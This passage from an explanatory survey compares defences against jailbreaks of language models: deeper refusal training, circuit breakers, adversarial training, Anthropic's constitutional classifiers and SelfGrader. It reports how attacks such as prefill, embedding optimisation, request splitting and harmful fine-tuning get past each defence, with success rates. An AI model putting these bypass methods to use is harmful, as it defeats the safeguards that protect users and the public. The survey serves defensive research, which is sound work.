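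The protection weakens when the harmful opening is much longer than those in training. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested a version of Gemma-2-9B with this kind of training on openings of 500 tokens. The retrained model refused to continue 47 to 61 percent of the time, depending on the set of requests, compared with at most 1.3 percent for the original. The training did not increase wrong refusals on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the retrained model refused 12.8 percent and the original 14.0 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than a quarter of the time after only 100 harmful tokens.

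Longer training examples might only push attackers to use longer openings, so *Any-Depth Alignment* proposes a check during generation. At regular intervals, the server inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn and generates a trial continuation. If the model starts to refuse, the server stops the answer. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95 percent, even after 500 harmful tokens. A second version skips the trial continuation and applies a simple classifier to the hidden states at the marker. It stopped nearly all harmful continuations on the open models, up to 2,500 tokens in, and refused almost no harmless requests. The check has to run on a server that the attacker does not control.

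Other training methods may also affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares its staged training with direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On three models, staged training suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly over the first 128 tokens. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with direct preference optimisation.

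Deeper training defends well against prefill, but less well against an attacker who can intervene at every token, as JULI's high score against the retrained Llama showed.

### Circuit breakers

Refusal training teaches a model what to say, but leaves it able to produce a harmful answer if an attacker gets past the refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt the hidden states behind such answers, whatever prompt led to them. For a harmful answer, let *u* be the original model's hidden state and *u*′ the retrained model's. For harmless text, call them *v* and *v*′. The method minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

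$$c_1 \max\big(0,\ \cos(u', u)\big) + c_2\,\lVert v' - v\rVert$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the hidden states for harmful answers away from their old direction until they no longer support a coherent answer. The second term keeps the other hidden states as they were. Developers need examples of harmful answers but not of attacks, which may help the defence work against new attacks.

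Zou and colleagues measured these results with HarmBench's requests and classifier. The last row shows the share of harmless requests that each model refused in a test built from real conversations.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B, before | After | Mistral-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| PAIR (black-box) | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| Prefill (gray-box) | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
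| GCG (white-box) | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Optimised embeddings (white-box) | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Altered hidden states (white-box) | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

Circuit breakers hardly changed general ability, but they nearly tripled refusals of harmless requests on Llama-3-8B. A service that receives a million harmless requests a day would refuse 40,000 more of them. Circuit breakers also helped against images optimised with full access to the model, cutting one vision-language model's compliance with harmful requests by 84 percent.

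The result on embeddings did not hold up. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Leo Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to the embedding attack and succeeded on every request. The original team had called this access unrealistically strong, which is fair for API customers, but people who download a model do have it. Circuit breakers held up much better against an attacker with only the top five logprobs, as JULI's low score on a defended model shows.

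### Training against altered vectors

Another approach is to attack the model's vectors during training. At each step, the developer searches for the small change δ to the embeddings or hidden states *X* that does the most damage, then adjusts the weights θ so that the model still refuses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon}\ L(\theta,\ X + \delta)$$

*L* is high when the model moves towards a harmful answer, and ε limits the size of the change. Gradients can guide the inner search, as they do in attacks on embeddings. Casper and colleagues cite research on vision models in which resistance to attacks on hidden states was a good indicator of resistance to attacks on inputs.

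Training a model against text attacks alone may not be enough. In tests by Zou and colleagues, GCG succeeded on only 7.8 percent of requests to R2D2, an open model trained against GCG's text prompts, but optimised embeddings succeeded on 46.3 percent and altered hidden states on 30.7 percent. R2D2 also scored 6.00 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared with 7.60 for the ordinary Mistral model. The two models differ in other training too, so not all of that loss comes from the defence.

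Training on altered vectors should close part of this gap, but only for changes about as large as those used in training. The limit on those changes, ε, has to be small enough that the altered prompt keeps its meaning, and an attacker who can send any vector can exceed it.

### Classifiers that the attacker cannot see

A classifier outside the model can block a harmful answer even when the model complies with the request. The attacker learns only whether the system blocked the exchange. This gives at most one bit of information per attempt, much less than the scores that Hayase and colleagues used against OpenAI's moderation service. A classifier that reads answers also works against attackers who supply vectors or change token probabilities on the provider's server.

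Anthropic's version began with *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to block universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that work on most questions in a dangerous field, such as chemical weapons. The team wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and had a language model generate examples from it to train two classifiers. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer at any token.

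Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers and offered rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got the guarded model to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. That version also refused many harmless requests. A later version blocked over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14 percent for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

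*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. Such tricks can make the model less useful. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74 percent to 32 percent, and another lowered it to 49 percent. Anthropic responded with a classifier that checks the prompt and the answer together.

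The newest version first applies a simple classifier to the model's hidden states, which adds almost no computation because the model has already produced them. It sends about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a larger classifier and combines the two scores. The provider thus uses internal information that it withholds from customers. The table counts a jailbreak as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

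| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real requests refused | Computing cost, first system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Hidden-state classifier, then a larger one | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

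The saving in compute is clear, and refusing one request in 2,000 is little compared with the several percent that circuit breakers refused. The gain in security is less certain. One success in 198,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the oldest system's rate of 0.019. Cunningham and colleagues also note that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, with much effort and automated tools. Later in 2026, the black-box attack by Zhu, Wang and colleagues got nearly all of its biology requests past Anthropic's deployed classifiers. These classifiers also cover only a few catastrophic subjects, so they leave most of the requests in AdvBench or HarmBench to the model's own training.

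### Using logits to detect jailbreaks

SelfGrader, by Zhang and colleagues, puts logits to work for the defender. Before the model answers a prompt, a guard model grades how malicious the prompt is from 0 to 100. The guard can be a second copy of the same model. SelfGrader ignores the grade that the guard would write and reads the probabilities of all 101 possible grades. It averages them into a score *s*<sup>+</sup>, then asks separately how harmless the prompt is and gets *s*<sup>−</sup>. The final score is

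$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,s^{+} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(100 - s^{-})$$

and the system blocks the prompt if *s* is above 50. Suppose the guard gives a malice grade of 90 a probability of 0.7 and a grade of 80 a probability of 0.3, so *s*<sup>+</sup> is 87. If *s*<sup>−</sup> is 10, the final score is 88.5 and the system blocks the prompt.

On Llama-3-8B, SelfGrader reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 9.98 to 0.11 percent and blocked 1.91 percent of harmless prompts. It also stopped every attempt by a version of random search aimed at SelfGrader itself. Without its question about harmlessness, it blocked 29 percent of harmless prompts, and without its question about malice, it let 48 percent of jailbreaks through.

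The improvement is smaller than it sounds, since the six attacks mostly failed even without a defence. Park and colleagues reached 88 percent attack success on the same model with logprob-guided search. SelfGrader took 0.77 seconds to check each prompt and the model took 0.86 seconds to answer, so checking first nearly doubles the wait. Customers of a closed model that returns no logprobs can't use that model as the guard, but they can run an open one instead.

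### When the attacker runs the model

An attacker who has the weights can bypass all of these defences except those built into the weights, and further training can weaken those too. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and within six training steps the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. Their deeper safety training made the model somewhat more resistant, but training on harmful data still overcame its safeguards.

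Penalising changes to the first few tokens of an answer during fine-tuning limited the damage from harmful examples. With the penalty, training on these examples raised the attack success rate to 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent for ordinary training over the same full run. A provider can impose the penalty on customers who fine-tune a model through its API, but someone with a local copy can train without it.

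Circuit breakers and training against altered vectors can still slow an attacker who only sends prompts to a local copy. They offer much less protection against one who optimises embeddings, as Schwinn's result shows, or who retrains the model. An open model is more durably protected if it never learns the dangerous knowledge. Removing that knowledge afterwards is unreliable, as Schwinn and colleagues found with the model trained to forget Harry Potter.
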